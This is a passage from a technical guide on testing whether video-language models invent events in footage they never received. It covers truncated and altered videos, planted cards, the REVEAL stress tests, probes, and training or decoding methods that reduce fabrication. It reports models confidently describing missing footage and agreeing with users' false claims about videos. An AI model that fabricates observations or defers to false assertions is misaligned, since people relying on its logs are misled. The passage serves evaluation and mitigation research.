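However, if a damaged stretch of the file caused the decoder to stop early, editing software may write a copy without the damage. The researcher should therefore also send a full-length copy made with the same software. If that copy has a token count near 120,000 and the original's is near 11,000, the problem is probably in the original file.

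An entry timed after the cut may describe a real event that the model saw earlier and gave the wrong time, so testers need to compare late entries with events before the cut. The prompt can also contribute, because a request for a log of "the full 20 minutes" implies that there should be entries after 10:00. Running the test with and without those words would show how much they matter. Testers can also cut one copy in the middle of an action and another at a quiet moment, since an unfinished action can lead the model to make up the rest.

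If the log stops at 10:00, the model can evidently stop where the footage ends, but this doesn't show that it received all of the original recording.

### Replacing the later part

Cutting a file also shortens its running time, which may give the model a clue. To avoid this, the researcher can replace everything after the first ten minutes with black frames, random noise or another recording, such as someone repairing a bicycle. The sound needs replacing too, or the clatter of blocks will continue. The model should then log a black screen, static or a bicycle after 10:00, and any further play with blocks in its log is invented.

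A model that usually detects one kind of replacement video can miss another. REVEAL, a set of stress tests for video models by Sethuraman and colleagues, asks about the first or last action in a cooking video after replacing the video with a black screen or an unrelated recording. The answer options include one saying that the video doesn't settle the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option for 9 per cent of questions about a ten-second black video, but answered 72 per cent of questions about unrelated recordings correctly. GPT-5-nano scored 57 per cent on black videos and 28 per cent on unrelated ones.

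Gemini often answers as if there were something to see even when the whole video is black, so if it describes more play over a black screen, that is weak evidence that the later footage never arrived. The bicycle would be a better test for Gemini, and the black screen for GPT-5-nano. For a model that hasn't been tested on all-black video, it makes sense to try both.

The length of the black video also matters. Gemini's score fell to 1 per cent on a 45-second black video, while GPT-5-nano's barely changed. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest that more empty frames may make Gemini rely more on the wording of the prompt, though they call this speculation. They did not test anything as long as ten minutes, and their questions named plausible cooking actions, which a request for a log might not do.

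### Moving and reversing segments

Moving a late segment to the front can show whether the model would have reported an event if it had received the footage. If the researcher moves the last 100 seconds of the play session to the beginning, the child puts the blocks back in the box at 1:20 instead of 19:40, within the part that reaches the model. An entry near 1:20 would suggest that the model can recognise the event and previously lacked the footage. If the log still has the child tidying up at 19:40 and nothing at 1:20, the model is probably writing the usual ending to a play session.

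A model that has all the footage can still fail this test if the activity has a familiar order. When Sethuraman and colleagues rearranged the steps in cooking videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69 per cent of questions according to the new order. GPT-5-nano scored 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and people scored 95 per cent. The test may produce fewer false alarms with videos of free play, which has a looser order than a recipe.

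Playing a segment backwards is less useful for testing coverage, because a model can have every frame in its input and still fail to use their order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano both reported nothing odd in a reversed clip of water being poured into a cup. If the reversed video shows the tower rising from the floor and the log describes an ordinary fall, the model may still have received that footage. Some actions, such as rocking from side to side, also look much the same in both directions.

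### Planted events

A planted event is a distinctive clip that the researcher inserts into the recording at a known time, such as a bright card showing a large three-digit number for five seconds. If the log contains the right number, the model almost certainly received that part of the video, because a guess would be right about one time in a thousand.

The clip should replace five seconds of footage in a copy, because inserting it would shift every later event by five seconds. Each clip needs a different number, so that a model that reports one card twice doesn't get credit for both. The usual prompt should ask for anything unexpected in the video, since a model told to log only the child's actions would be right to leave out a card. The prompt should not mention cards, because that encourages the model to answer yes falsely and, in Gemini's agentic mode, could make it search for the card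 without loading the rest of the recording.

A model can miss an image planted in a video because it didn't receive the image or because it didn't recognise it. In *Factorized Context Attention*, Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity by counting only planted images that the model recognised when shown them alone. They placed images at 11 depths in long videos, and accuracy fell as frame sampling skipped more of them. A planted image therefore needs to stay on screen for at least as long as the gap between sampled frames.

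Comparing early and late plants further helps to distinguish the two explanations. If a model detects 80 per cent of early plants and recognises late ones equally well, the chance of it missing three late plants in a row is 0.2³, or 0.008, so poor recognition is unlikely to explain three such misses.

The figure of 0.008 is correct only if the 80 per cent detection rate is exact. Suppose that rate comes from detecting 8 of 10 early plants. The model has then missed two early plants and all three late ones, or 5 of 13. If position made no difference, the chance that all three late plants would be among the five misses is 10 in 286, or about 0.035. This is still fairly strong evidence, but much weaker than a probability of 0.008 would be, and testing more plants would make the result more reliable.

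The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, which is false if all three late plants use the same card and its colours blend into the room. The researcher can avoid this by making several copies of the video and placing each card early in some and late in others.

In the 20-minute play session, the researcher might divide the recording into six parts of 200 seconds and put one plant at a random moment in each. Five copies with new random times would contain 30 plants. With the cutoff at 110 seconds, only two or three of the 30 would normally fall fully within the footage the model receives. A model that detects 80 per cent of the plants it receives would report about two cards, all from the first 110 seconds. The researcher could then put more plants in the first few minutes to find the cutoff.

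| Early plants reported | Late plants reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | The model received footage from the whole recording |
| Most | None | The later footage did not arrive, or the model ignored it |
| Some | Some | The plants are hard to recognise or fall between frames |
| None | None | No video arrived, or the prompt gave the model no reason to report the plants |

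If only the early planted cards appear in the model's log, the input token count can help show whether the model never received the later footage or received it but didn't use it. Planted cards also test timestamps, because the researcher knows exactly when each one appeared. A log that gives the right number at the wrong time shows that the model received the footage but got the timing wrong.

Developers use planted images to advertise how much video a model can handle. Alibaba inserted one conspicuous frame at different positions in long videos and asked Qwen3-VL-235B a question about it. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the model was right every time for videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5 per cent of the time for videos of about two hours. These figures, which are Alibaba's own, suggest that late footage can reach the model and influence its answers, but finding one striking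 frame in response to a question is much easier than logging everything a child does.

*Video Detective* (2025) similarly criticises the test for hiding only one image at one position in an hour of video. *NeMo* (2025) objects to plants that look nothing like the rest of the video, such as still pictures of fruit, and uses clips from the same source video instead. Conspicuous plants are better for testing coverage, because a miss is less likely to come from poor recognition, while clips that match the footage are better for testing whether a model notices ordinary events. A researcher who codes behaviour could use both, planting a few cards and a few clips from another session in which the same child performs one of the coded behaviours.

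A model can miss a clip inserted into a video even when the video wasn't truncated. In an example from *Video Panels for Long Video Understanding* (2025), a model couldn't answer a question about a man walking along a shore because none of the frames it received came from that short clip.

### The REVEAL stress tests

The false alarms described above come from models that received a video and answered as if it showed something else, and REVEAL measures how often this happens. One version of the paper by Sethuraman and colleagues covers 11 models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and eight versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A longer version adds Gemini 2.5 Flash. Not every test was run on every model, and newer models have replaced most of them.

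REVEAL has five tests. One covers expectations about how events unfold, and includes the videos with missing steps, reversed clips and inserted faults described earlier. Another uses the black, unrelated and rearranged cooking videos. In a third, the user claims to have studied the video carefully, makes a false statement about it and asks the model to agree or disagree. A fourth covers camera movement. The last tests whether a model can combine information from several frames, by replacing each frame with four mostly black copies that each show different strips of the picture.

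The table gives the percentage of correct responses for three models. The last row gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the frames were split up.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a false claim about the video | 90 | 79 | 48 | 30 | 50 |
| Recognise that a black video shows no action | 100 | 9 | 57 | 16 | 20–25 |
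| Recognise that the video is unrelated | 96 | 72 | 28 | 23 | 20–25 |
| Follow the order shown after rearrangement | 95 | 69 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Name the camera movement | 98 | 24 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Keep a right answer when frames are split up | 97 | 11 | 35 | 8 | – |

Across the black, unrelated and rearranged videos, between 56 and 70 per cent of the models' wrong answers about cooking matched the order of the original recipe, compared with 3 per cent of people's wrong answers. If the models' errors had been spread evenly across three wrong options, about a third would have matched.

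Ten of the 11 models did worse than chance at rejecting false claims. Sethuraman and colleagues link this to instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 38 per cent of the false claims before this training and 29 per cent after it. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that tends to agree with any claim would score as badly as one that defers to a confident user. Adding an equal number of true claims would have distinguished between these models, and Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge in the longer version of the paper that the test lacks them.

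Splitting the frames has a confound too, because it quadruples their number and a model with a fixed limit then receives less of the scene. To check this, the researchers cut single pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini scored 40 per cent with the sequence and 76 per cent with the grid, so it has trouble combining even four frames. Its very low score in the table also depends on the option to answer that the video doesn't settle the question. Without that option, it kept 51 per cent of its right answers. When it had the option, it presumably chose it often, which it rarely did with black videos.

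### Real video and random noise

REVEAL tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt might be a question about what was happening in the video. A biased prompt seems to contain its own answer, such as a list of the steps for making an omelette followed by a question about the last action. For each kind, REVEAL measured how much the model's prediction for the first word of its answer changed when the real video was replaced with a black one or with random noise.

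The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of each possible next token *x* with the real video and *Q*(*x*) is its probability with the replacement. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Comparison | Neutral prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real video and black video | 4.27 | 0.48 |
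| Real video and random noise | 1.98 | 0.10 |

To see how large these divergences are, suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model gives one of them a 90 per cent chance with the real video. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 1.98 would mean that noise cut this chance to about 8 per cent, and a divergence of 0.10 would mean a cut to about 72 per cent. So the video still had some influence under the biased prompt, but not much. Sethuraman and colleagues call the outputs near-identical and the video effectively causally inert, which is slightly stronger than a divergence of 0.10 supports.

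The experiment used only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the longer version shows, although the abstract of the 11-model version attributes this result to "several models". It also measured only the start of the answer, so the rest of a long log could depend on the video more or less than its first word. The video's influence declines as prompts become more assertive, but not quite as steadily as the researchers describe. In their figures for black video, the divergence rises from 2.06 for a weak suggestion to 2.24 for a strong one.

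When shown a black video and asked a neutral, open question, the same model correctly reported that it could see nothing, but with the biased prompt it gave the same answer for the black video as for the real one. A researcher who runs any of these tests with a simplified, neutral prompt may therefore get a much better result than the prompt used in practice would give.

### Where the visual evidence disappears

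REVEAL also used linear probes to look for the point where Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses visual information. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact about the video from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that stage and easy to extract.

| Stage | Forward or reversed (chance 50%) | Camera movement (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video encoder | 73% | 39% |
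| Early language layers | 66–68% | 32–37% |
| Late language layers | 51–53% | About 34% |

The encoder captured the direction of time fairly well, but the language model lost this information somewhere between its 9th and 18th layers. Camera movement was barely detectable at any stage, so correcting the late layers could not recover it.

The probe results do not prove that the information was gone, because a linear probe may miss information that the late layers store in a more complicated form. The encoder and language layers also needed different kinds of probe, so the fall from 68 to about 52 per cent within the language layers is better evidence than the fall from the encoder's 73 per cent. The researchers could not probe Gemini or GPT-5-nano, because the companies do not release the models' internal activity.

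If someone tests a log by replacing a segment of the video and the answer doesn't change, the new footage may not have reached the model, the encoder may not have registered the difference, or the language model may have overridden it. Bright cards with large numbers are useful partly because they make the last two explanations unlikely.

### Mirage Probes

In a June 2026 study, Ben-Levi and colleagues asked whether a model's internal activity can also show that it is ignoring an image it did receive. They ran each question about a still image with and without the image, and labelled the answer by comparing the two runs.

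They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They measured similarity by counting the words in each response, ignoring their order, and required a score above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They labelled an answer non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or said it needed the image. If the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer with it, they called the case ambiguous and left it out of the main experiments.

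Differences in topic could make these labels easy to predict, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. They kept a question if some versions led to mirage-like answers and others did not, which gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same wording. They then trained probes to predict the label and, for comparison, a simple classifier on the words of the answers alone.

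The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers for the matched pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time. VQA-RAD is a set of questions about medical scans.

| Model and questions | Words of the answer | Internal activity with the image | Change in activity between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
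| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The model's internal activity in the run with the image predicted the label better than the words did, but sometimes only slightly. The change in activity between the two runs predicted it best. This result is less impressive than it looks because the label also comes from comparing the two runs, so the classifier may partly be detecting how similar the answers were.

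The label is only a proxy for ignoring the image, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. A model might answer that the child is holding a red block both when it has the video and when it doesn't. That answer would be labeled mirage-like even if the model guessed red without the video and detected red with it. A model may also correctly report that an image is missing, yet ignore an image when it receives one.

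Excluding ambiguous cases is a particular problem for video logs, because a model that gives one story without the footage and a different one with part of it would count as ambiguous, even though it may have made up both. The researchers also dropped a third model and a fourth set of questions because they produced too few non-mirage-like answers. These results do not show whether the probes would work on video. Users of commercial models cannot run the probes, but they can still compare answers with and without the footage.

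### Repeated runs

A simpler approach is to send the same video several times and see which details change. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of missing medical images varied from run to run. An entry that changes from a toy horse to a toy dog to a doll across three runs is suspicious for the same reason.

Repeated runs tend to expose odd invented details but miss the most predictable ones. If the model is equally likely to name any of ten toys, the chance that three runs all name the same toy is 10 × 0.1³, or 1 per cent. But if it has a 95 per cent chance of describing the child tidying up at the end of the session, three runs will all include the tidying 86 per cent of the time, even with no footage of it.

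Repeated runs can also agree because of the model's settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero it normally makes the same choices every time. In one part of REVEAL, Sethuraman and colleagues ran each condition five times at temperature zero. Identical answers from such runs show that the procedure is repeatable, but they add almost nothing to the evidence from a single run. An entry can also vary even though the event is real, for example if the child's hand hides a toy and the model describes the toy differently each time.

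Repeated runs are more informative when the researcher also changes the footage. Suppose an entry appears in all five runs with the original video and in none of five runs where the stretch it describes has been replaced. If the replacement made no difference, the chance that all five appearances would come from the original video would be only 1 in 252. If the entry appears in all ten runs, its consistency comes from something other than that stretch of video.

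### Asking the model what it watched

When asked whether it watched the whole recording, a model generates its reply from the same input as the log. It doesn't necessarily have any record of how much of the file failed to arrive.

REVEAL provides indirect evidence on this. When the entire video was black, Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely chose the option that the answer could not be determined. Most of the models also agreed with a confident user's false claims more than half the time. A question such as "You watched all 20 minutes, didn't you?" invites the same kind of agreement. Expressing doubt can have the opposite effect, as when Gemini withdrew a correct entry after GDELT questioned it.

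A researcher can test such replies by asking the same question about the full recording and about a copy cut at 10:00. Suppose the model claims to have watched all 20 minutes in 98 per cent of runs with the full recording and 95 per cent of runs with the cut copy. If a tenth of all uploads are truncated, the claim would lower the chance that a given upload was truncated from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent.

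A question about content is harder to answer by guessing than a yes-or-no question. The researcher can watch the last half minute, pick a detail that nobody could guess from the opening, such as the colour of a coat that someone hangs on the door, and ask the model about it. A right answer is evidence that the model received the footage, though a wrong one could still come from poor recognition.

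## What reduces fabrication

If the later footage never reached the model, it has to be sent again in a form that does. Changes to the prompt, the model's training or the way it selects words can't supply the missing footage, but they can make the model decline to describe it or rely more on the frames it has.

### Splitting the recording

A program can cut the play session into short segments and send each one with the same prompt. It then adds each segment's start time to the times the model gives, so an event at 0:42 in a segment that starts at 15:00 is at 15:42 of the session.

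Short segments limit timing errors. With 100-second segments, the program can reject an entry at 2:30 as impossible, and the model can't misplace a real event by more than 100 seconds. If the fault in the example cut every upload at 110 seconds, splitting would also avoid it, because all twelve segments would arrive whole.

The program still has to confirm that the model processed each segment in full. At Gemini's low resolution, 100 seconds of video should take about 10,000 tokens, so a count of 4,000 would be a reason to resend the segment. The program can also insert a card near the end of a segment and check whether the model reports it. Static processing suits this confirmation better than agentic mode, whose step record doesn't show which seconds the model loaded. If a segment keeps failing, the program should mark a gap in the log.

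Gaps can occur even when every upload works. In *HourVideo* (2024), a benchmark of 500 videos, two older models captioned more than 96 per cent of the one-minute segments, which could still leave about two minutes of an hour without a caption. Gemini 1.5 Pro left 16 per cent of the benchmark's questions unanswered, possibly because of content filters or privacy rules, either of which a recording of a young child might trigger. An answer also doesn't prove that the model received the footage, since GPT-4 answered more than 99 per cent of the questions without any video.

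Splitting may also make the entries more accurate. The three systems that Gong and colleagues tested were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate when given the right stretch of video than when given the whole recording. But if the event's location is unknown, the program has to send every segment, and the model may invent the event in any segment that lacks it. If a model falsely reports the tower falling in 5 per cent of the segments where it doesn't fall, the chance of at least one false report in 11 such segments is 43 per cent.

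With twelve segments, about 5 per cent of 5-second events and 58 per cent of 60-second ones will cross a segment boundary. Cutting a video mid-action also recreates the conditions of Chen and colleagues' sports clips, so the model may report a fall that only the next segment shows.

Overlapping the segments ensures that at least one of them contains the whole of any short event. If a new 100-second segment starts every 90 seconds, this works for events of up to 10 seconds. The model then processes about 11 per cent more video and produces some duplicate entries. A cup that drops at 1:35 appears at 1:35 in the first segment and at 0:05 in the second, which starts at 1:30. The program has to merge these two entries without merging separate drops that happen close together.

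Overlap between segments doesn't restore the wider context. A model that receives only 15:00 to 16:40 can't tell that the child is rebuilding a tower that fell earlier. The researcher can include notes from previous segments in the prompt, but a fabricated entry in those notes may lead to others. A separate pass over widely spaced frames from the whole session is a safer source for the outline.

### Codes for missing evidence

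A coding form needs two codes besides "present" and "absent". "Not observed" means that the model received frames from the interval, but none shows the behaviour. This is a weaker claim than "absent", because a short action can fall between frames. "Not received" means that the model received no frames from the interval.

Software should assign the "not received" code from its record of the upload, because the model cannot reliably detect what is missing. In the example, the software would enter that code for 109 of the 120 ten-second intervals without querying the model.

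The closest measurements of what such codes might achieve come from tests of prompts that allow a model to decline, and the results vary widely. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) told three video models to say when a question could not be answered from the video. The models declined only 3 to 7 per cent of the unanswerable questions that they had previously tried to answer. One of the three had 72 billion parameters, so small size doesn't explain the failure, but all three are now old.

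Ahmed and colleagues found a much larger effect with still images. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Invalid images are either blank or wrong.

| Prompt | Mirages on invalid images | Refusals on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to decline unsupported questions | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Decide first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |

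If the 38 per cent applied to behaviour coding, the model would leave about 46 of the 120 intervals uncoded even when the whole session had arrived. A "not received" code that software assigns from an accurate upload record would not cause these omissions.

By contrast, telling the same model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45 to 90 per cent. A coding form that requires a bare code may have a similar effect, though that study did not test one.

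The wording of a question also affects fabrication. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model correctly answered that there was no cat in a video, but when asked for the cat's breed, it named one. The researchers tried splitting each question into simpler ones about whether the things it mentioned were in the video. This improved accuracy less than training did and required six times the resources for evaluation. A researcher can still use the method sparingly, for example by asking whether a toy horse appears before asking what the child does with it.

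### Training models to decline

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported a two-stage training method for still images. The first stage trains only the projector, which passes visual information to the language model. For each question, the projector learns to match the text with the correct image rather than with four incorrect ones.

The second stage trains small add-ons to the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

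The researchers applied the method to ten models, training some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. On new questions, the mirage rate for invalid images fell in every run, from a range of 45.0–88.2 per cent to 2.9–18.1 per cent. The run with the lowest rate was also among those that lost the most performance on questions that came with the right image. It refused 44 per cent of these questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 53 to 36 per cent.

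The next table shows where the improvement came from, using averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The smallest improvement is the most relevant to truncated video, because the opening of the play session is much more like a wrong image from the same field than a blank image. It shows the same room, child and toys as the missing part.

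Most of the benefit came from the second stage. After the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent. The types of image used in the second stage also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to decline only blank images, it produced no mirages on blank images but still produced them on 92 per cent of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77 per cent.

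These results suggest that a model learns to decline the kinds of input it declined in training. A truncated recording is a different kind because its opening is valid and only the rest is missing. A video version of the method would probably need to train on shortened recordings, with target answers that stop where the footage ends.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the input is invalid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions come with an invalid image, half of them blank and half wrong. Based on the four-run averages, training would cut mirages from about 22 to 5 but raise wrong refusals from about 25 to 141. This could still be worthwhile if a person handles the refused questions, since refusals, unlike mirages, are visible. The balance can also be adjusted. In one run, making the model less likely to refuse cut wrong refusals from 29 to 10 per cent but raised mirages from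 6 to 10 per cent.

Earlier work on video found the same trade-off. Yoon and colleagues changed a detail in thousands of video descriptions and had GPT-4 write questions about the altered descriptions that could not be answered from the real videos. They trained three models on these questions and an equal number of answerable ones. Before training, the models declined none of the unanswerable test questions.

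Training Video-LLaVA to imitate example answers led it to decline 66 per cent of unanswerable questions, but also half of the answerable questions it used to get right. When it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead, those figures were 59 per cent and 14 per cent. The other two models also lost fewer correct answers with the second kind of training, but they declined slightly fewer unanswerable questions.

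A similar method can teach a model not to give a time for an event that isn't in the video. *Learning to Refuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained models that locate described events. A typical trick request was to find when the chef cuts steaks in a video of a chef cooking pasta. The model earned a reward equal to its temporal IoU if the event was present, or 1 for giving no time if it was absent. Further rewards encouraged it to explain the mismatch and correct the request.

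The researchers tested the models on 100 events that were in the videos and 100 that were not, with the absent ones written by people. They published combined scores, from which readers can work out the number of refusals.

| Model | Absent events refused, before → after | Real events refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Time-R1 | 38 → 62 | 20 → 19 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 29 → 56 | 17 → 21 |
| VideoChat-R1-Thinking | 35 → 52 | 19 → 23 |

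Accuracy on an ordinary test of locating events changed by less than one point. All three models still gave times for at least 38 of the 100 absent events. An older model, TimeChat, gave times for all 100, despite an instruction in the prompt to refuse.

Requests that closely resembled a real event were the hardest to refuse. On another test, Time-R1 scored 71 on handling absent events after training when the request changed one detail of a real event, and 93 when it changed three. In the play session, one such request would be to find when the child puts the blocks away, if the model received only footage of the child taking them out.

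Both video studies used events or details that were absent from the video, not missing footage, so it is an inference that a model trained this way would also decline to describe the last 18 minutes of a truncated recording.

### Contrastive decoding

Other methods change how the model chooses each token, without retraining it. A language model scores every possible next token, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to appear. Contrastive decoding calculates these scores once with the original video and once with a degraded version, then favours tokens that score higher with the original.

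Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SEASON*, use two degraded versions. One adds random noise to the visual information. The other blends each frame with the average of all the frames, which obscures the order of events but keeps much of each picture. The new score for a token is

(1 + α) × *original* − α × (*w*ₛ × *noisy* + *w*ₜ × *blended*)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The weights *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ add up to 1, and the larger one goes to the version that causes the bigger shift in the model's attention between frames.

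Suppose α is 1 and the model is choosing between "stacks" and "drops". With the original video, "stacks" scores 2.0 and "drops" 1.8. With the degraded versions, "stacks" still scores 2.0 but "drops" falls to 0.8. The new scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 for "stacks" and 2 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 2.8 for "drops". The model now picks "drops", the word whose score depended on the video.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three models. The first column covers three benchmarks, and the last two columns cover parts of one of them.

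| Model | Average of three hallucination benchmarks | Order of events | Scene changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 59.0 → 64.3 | 53.0 → 77.5 | 63.7 → 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.3 → 66.5 | 59.0 → 77.7 | 74.9 → 71.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 59.6 → 61.6 | 38.0 → 50.3 | 51.2 → 49.9 |

The large gains on the order of events fit the design, since blending the frames removes that information. The scores for scene changes fell slightly. Wu and colleagues chose the better of two settings for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated the results. They also gave the models only eight frames per video. In the play session, eight evenly spaced frames would be two and a half minutes apart.

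Cai and colleagues create the degraded version by measuring how much attention goes to the video just before the answer begins, then adjusting the model's internal representation of the video to reduce that attention. Contrasting the two versions gave the best result in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on two hallucination benchmarks by 1.3 and 3.1 points. The method took roughly four to six times as long as ordinary decoding, and it requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have.

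Increasing the model's attention to the video is not a remedy by itself. When the researchers did this and let the model answer from the altered representation alone, accuracy fell in three of four tests. They suggest the extra attention may go to parts of the video that are irrelevant to the question.

*Unstitching the Chimera* describes a method that intervenes only when an answer looks risky. Its risk score rises when the model draws on many separate parts of the video, or when the model's attention shifts between frames during processing. But counting often requires evidence from several parts of the video, and logging a whole session requires evidence from all of it. An early version of the score wrongly flagged 22 per cent of counting questions, and a correction for such questions reduced this to 10 per cent.

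With LLaVA-Video-7B, the method raised accuracy on a set of video questions from 73.2 to 75.1 per cent. At half the frame rate, accuracy was 68.0 per cent without the method and 70.0 with it. The gain was about two points in both cases, so the method helped the model use the remaining frames but did not make up for the missing ones.

Contrastive decoding has the same limit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors may persist when the model has missed the visual evidence. If the entry for 9:35 is a guess from the prompt alone, a candidate word that scores *x* with the original video also scores *x* with the degraded one. Its corrected score is (1 + α)*x* − α*x*, which equals *x*, so the guess doesn't change. A guess that also draws on the opening 110 seconds may change, but it can't depend on what the child did at 9:35.
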